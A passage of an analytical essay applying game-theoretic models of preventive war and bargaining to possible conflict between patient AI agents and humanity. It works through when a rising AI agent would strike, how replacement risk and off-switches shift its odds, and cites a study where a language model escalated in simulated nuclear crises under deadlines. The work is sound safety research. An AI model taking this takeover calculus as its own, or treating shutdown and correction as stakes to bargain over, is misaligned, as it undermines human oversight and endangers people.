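If war costs each player 5, the right side of the inequality is just under 10. For players who discount at 4% a year, the left side is 4.6, so they could keep the peace if the declining power made the offers, although they would fight under Fearon's procedure. For players who discount at 1%, the left side is 19.6, and they would fight under any procedure.

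The rising side could also limit its own growth. Fearon notes that it may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. He interprets the old European practice of compensation as an example of this. A state that had gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Giving up new strength is more convincing than promising not to use it. Before 1914, Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria and Germany could not have enforced the promise once Russia's army had grown.

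Fearon treats this problem as one of several causes of the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thinks fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war.

Doubt about the future weakens the preventive motive but may not remove it. In the example with a δ of 0.96 and a c of 5, the declining side would attack if it saw more than about a 10% chance that its rival's power would rise. This low threshold depends on the assumption that the rising side makes all the demands. Tingley cites Bismarck, who at first thought it foolish to let an enemy choose when to start an inevitable war, but later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

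### Sudden and gradual growth

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the change in power within one period is larger than the surplus from avoiding a fight. To keep the peace, a rising side can offer only what it can hand over now, because nobody will believe its promises about later. It can offer one year's prize if power shifts within a year, and several years' worth if the shift takes longer.

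Suppose again that the rising side's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.5, and that fighting would permanently destroy 10% of the prize. If the shift is sudden, the declining side, an institution that discounts at 4% a year, will attack. If the chance rises steadily over at least five years, the rising side can prevent an attack by leaving the whole prize to the institution until the shift is complete. A declining side that discounts at 1% a year puts less weight on those early years, so the shift would have to take about twenty years.

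When the disputed good is itself a source of power, as territory often is, giving a rival more of it makes the rival harder to satisfy. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king whose payments to Danish invaders brought them back for more. They also show a way out, which Fearon worked out in 1996. If each small concession strengthens the rival only slightly, and the rival will stay peaceful until the next one, the other side can keep the peace by conceding gradually.

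In one example of this model, a rival starts with 10% of the prize, and its chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share. By fighting, it would lose the equivalent of one year of the whole prize. Each year the other side concedes just enough to prevent war. After ten years, the rival holds about 39% if the discount factor δ is 0.96 and 20% if δ is 0.99. A more patient rival accepts smaller concessions because it puts more weight on the bargaining strength each one adds.

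Conceding land in instalments fails to prevent a fight if one instalment would sharply increase the recipient's power, as when the next strip of land includes the only mountain pass. If both sides are patient enough, the side holding the pass would lose too much in the future by conceding it, the other side will not settle for less, and they fight.

### When the rising side would strike

Now take the rising side's view, and suppose it has nothing to gain from peace. Its chance of winning after t years is

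P(t) = 1 − 0.9e^(−0.2t),

so it starts at 10% and approaches certainty. Another year's delay raises this chance but postpones the prize. The rising side therefore waits until the growth rate of its chance, P′/P, has fallen to r + λ, which happens after

t = 5 ln[0.9 + 0.18/(r + λ)]

years.

| Rising side | r + λ | Years it waits | Chance of winning by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 1% | 14.7 | 95% |
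| Human institution | 4% | 8.4 | 83% |
| Officeholder who cares only about the present tenure | 29% | 2.1 | 41% |
| AI agent with a replacement hazard of 50% | 51% | 1.1 | 28% |

The numbers in P(t) are invented, but for any curve that rises at a decreasing rate, a more patient agent waits longer and is more dangerous when it acts.

In this example, the risk of retirement makes the agent much less likely to win, even though it also makes the agent act sooner, which may look like a reason not to retire AI models. With a hazard of 50% a year, the agent has a 57% chance of still being in service after 1.1 years. Its overall chance of winning is therefore about 16%, compared with 95% for an agent that can safely wait. This comparison assumes that the agent's successors do not share its aims. If they do, the risk of retirement does not make the agent act sooner, and retiring it does not end the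 threat.

Peace usually offers something as well. Let y be the share of the prize that the rising side receives while it waits, and C its one-off cost of fighting, in years of the whole prize. With ρ = r + λ, it now waits until

P′ = ρ(P − y − ρC).

P never quite reaches 1, so the agent never fights if its peaceful share, y, is at least 1 − ρC, where ρ is its discount rate. If C is 5, an institution that discounts at 4% never fights if it gets at least 80% of the prize, while an AI agent that discounts at 1% would have to get at least 95%. With a peaceful share of 50%, the institution would wait 14.4 years before fighting and the AI agent 18.7.

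A patient agent is therefore harder to satisfy permanently, at least when war causes a one-time loss. If fighting would instead permanently destroy 20% of the prize, either player would accept 80% of it, however patient it was.

### What the other side does in the meantime

The analysis so far assumes that the stronger side stands by for up to two decades while its rival grows, but it would more likely foresee that growth. Suppose both sides know P(t) and discount at 4% a year. Ignoring damage, the rising side's plan to fight after 8.4 years is worth about 59% of the prize to it today, so it will not accept less. The declining side has a 90% chance of winning if it fights now, so it will not accept less than 90%. Together they claim 149% of the prize, so peace is possible only if war would permanently destroy at least a third of it, which would reduce the combined claims to 100%.

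If both sides are more patient, the plan to wait is worth more and peace becomes harder. The result changes when only the rising side is patient:

| Rising side's rate | Declining side's rate | Permanent loss from war needed to make peace possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 42% |
| 4% | 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 1% | 29% | None |

In the third row, the players can trade early payoffs for later ones, as they could in the project that earned 100 a year. If war would destroy slightly more than 15% of the prize, the institution can keep everything for about 36 years, after which the AI agent takes almost everything. The agent prefers this to fighting at every point because it discounts later payoffs only slightly. A large difference in patience can therefore make peace easier, even though patience on both sides makes it harder.

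Such a deal is possible but not certain. An agent with a 95% chance of winning might not want to wait another twenty years if it could use that strength to ask for more. The table also assumes both sides know how fast the agent's power is growing.

In Fearon's model, once the rising side becomes stronger, it raises its demands and the other side gives way, so the rising side has no need to start a war. A patient AI agent that put off a conflict might therefore get better terms without ever fighting. Whether people would find this outcome much better than losing a war depends on what the agent demanded.

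### Why a longer future can itself favour war

Patience can lead to war even when neither side's power is changing. Two sides that do not trust each other have to keep spending on weapons, and a decisive victory ends the need for that spending. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models this with two equally strong players.

Suppose a prize yields 100 per round, and each player spends 10 per round on arms. If they settle, each gets half the prize, or 40 after paying for its arms. If they fight, 40 of this round's 100 is destroyed, but the winner takes the whole prize in every later round and needs no more arms. War thus destroys 40 once and saves 20 in each later round. For two equal players, fighting is better than settling if

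20δ/(1 − δ) > 40,

which means that δ exceeds about 0.67. At δ = 0.5, settling is worth 80 to each player and fighting 70. At δ = 0.8, settling is worth 200 and fighting 220.

If each round lasts a year, two institutions that discount at 4% would prefer armed peace to war only if war destroyed more than about 25 times their combined yearly spending on arms. For two AI agents that discount at 1%, the figure is about 100 times. These figures assume risk-neutral players. A player extremely averse to its own elimination would need a much stronger reason to fight.

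The idea is older than this model. Skaperdas and Syropoulos found in 1996 that players in conflict spend more on arms as the future becomes more important to them, according to McBride and Skaperdas. Garfinkel and Skaperdas made the argument about war and settlement in 2000 for a game with a fixed end. In the longer 2014 model, letting players choose their arms spending strengthens the result.

The folk theorem does not apply here, because the loser is out of the game and cannot punish the winner later. A binding agreement to disarm would remove the reason to fight, but the players cannot make one. AI agents or governments that could verify each other's weapons might be able to make such an agreement, and their patience would then support peace again.

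In Fearon's explanation, war happens because the rising side cannot pay enough in advance. A loan would solve this problem in principle, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that a lender could not rely on being repaid. In the arms model, by contrast, war can occur even when there is no limit on what one side can pay the other.

### Two experiments in which a longer future led to more conflict

Tingley tested Fearon's model in the laboratory. One participant proposed how to divide a resource, and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. If the responder accepted, the game continued to another round with a fixed and known probability. If the responder rejected, both paid a cost and a lottery gave the whole resource to one of them. The proposer's chance of winning this lottery increased after the first round, so the responder had reason to reject the first offer while their own odds were better.

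Participants chose the costly lottery more often when another round was more likely, as the theory predicts. The effect was clearer after they had some experience. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a higher chance of another round made people more cooperative, so the same treatment can have opposite effects in different games.

McBride and Skaperdas ran a separate test in which neither player's strength was declining. Participants chose between settling for a certain payoff and gambling on conflict, whose winner had the advantage in all later rounds. They again chose conflict more often as the chance of further rounds increased. The difference was clearest in comparison with one-round games, where winning had no later benefit.

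This result may depend partly on how destructive the conflict is. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the same experiment, compares a fixed level of destruction with one that depends on how heavily the players have armed. Cooperation is more likely in the second case. Since heavily armed opponents usually do more damage, a model with fixed destruction may exaggerate how readily a long future leads to war.

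Both main experiments varied the chance of another round, not the players' own patience. A lottery over money is also much easier to accept than a war. Neither experiment let a growing player choose when the conflict happened, so they test the reasons to fight early but not the growing player's reasons to wait.

### Conflict between AI systems and humanity

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to future AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He expects their power to keep growing because more training data and computing power can make models more capable, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve their own successors. People would then have reason to attack before the systems became too strong. The AI systems might foresee this and strike first.

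Sudden growth is the most worrying part of this argument, because gradual growth leaves time to keep the peace through a series of concessions. Sudden growth is also the least certain part. A model may suddenly pass a test that earlier models failed without a similar jump in its chance of winning a war. Goldstein argues that it is hard to convert test scores into a probability of victory. The same difficulty applies to the doubling times METR reports for the length of tasks that models can complete.

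The difficulty of measuring AI power could still lead to war by the other route, because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Goldstein therefore recommends better measurement, but this could strengthen the preventive motive if people saw clearly that they were about to lose their advantage. He also recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, which addresses that motive directly.

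Goldstein thinks that some disputes would be especially hard to settle because any settlement would change the balance of power. An AI system would become stronger if people accepted its right to improve itself, and weaker if it accepted an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because a limited right would still shift power to a limited degree. But in the model of instalments, limited shifts make compromise possible. A yearly increase in an AI system's computing power, conditional on inspections, would be closer to those instalments, while an off-switch that either works or does not is closer to the mountain pass.

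One objection is that there may be no single AI side to fight or bargain with, because different AI systems may have different goals and many may side with people. Goldstein replies that AI systems would not need a government, only enough collective decision-making to compete with human states, and that they might also fight as one side in a civil war. His reply shows that such a conflict is possible, but not that a loose group of AI systems would behave like one patient player. A group whose members expected to be replaced at different times probably would not.

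Goldstein's model also assumes that AI systems and people have roughly equal power, and he accepts that it does not cover AI systems that become far stronger. Such systems would lose little by fighting, and the surplus that makes bargaining worthwhile would almost disappear. An agent that discounts the future at 1% would have more reason to wait until it is that strong than an agent that discounts more steeply.

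The declining side could also be another state. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligent AI. Its rivals might expect to have no bargaining power afterwards, and the leading state could hardly make a credible promise not to use its advantage. The players here are governments, so the risk depends on human patience, but a government advised by a very patient AI might be more willing to attack.

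### Can commitment or trade prevent such a war?

Preventive war requires that the rising side be unable to make binding commitments. Advanced AI systems might be better at making them than states are, for example if others could inspect their code. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) that being able to commit credibly and reveal private information would remove some of the usual causes of war, but that AI systems might lack these abilities or still have reasons to fight. In DiGiovanni's later bargaining model, for instance, agents can lock in incompatible demands.

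A commitment would also have to hold after the agent gains the power that makes the commitment necessary. An agent might sincerely bind its present version to modest demands, but its developer might then replace that version with one that has no such limit. A commitment that covers the whole line of models would be much more useful to a government deciding whether to act now than one that covers only the present version.

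Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to make peace more valuable. They compare people and AI systems that have different goals to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side has reason to attack first. If the law let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, both sides could gain from trade year after year, and each would lose those gains by attacking.

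In the timing example, such rights raise the peaceful share y. In one respect they work best on a patient agent, because it gives more weight to the later gains from trade. But it also gives more weight to what it would gain by winning a fight, so it would need a larger share before it ruled out fighting altogether. Property rights could also add to the shift in power they are meant to make safe, because a patient owner's share of wealth tends to grow.

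Trade can prevent conflict only if fighting would destroy a good part of the gains from trade. An AI system that depended on people to run power stations and chip factories would lose a great deal by fighting them. Once it could run these itself, giving it property rights would protect people much less. The AI system would also have to believe that its rights would last. If it expected a government to seize its property within a few years, the promised income would give it little reason to avoid conflict.

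### Deadlines in simulated crises

No experiment has yet shown an AI agent waiting for years to become stronger. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers some related evidence. Language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, in some crises with no stated end and in others with a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended crises but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

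This fits the reasoning about timing, because a player that loses its chance to act at a known date has no reason to wait beyond it. It also means a model's restraint in an open-ended test is weak evidence of how it would behave under a deadline. But the scenario set the deadline, so the results don't measure the model's own discount rate, just as the stated discount factors in the donation game didn't.
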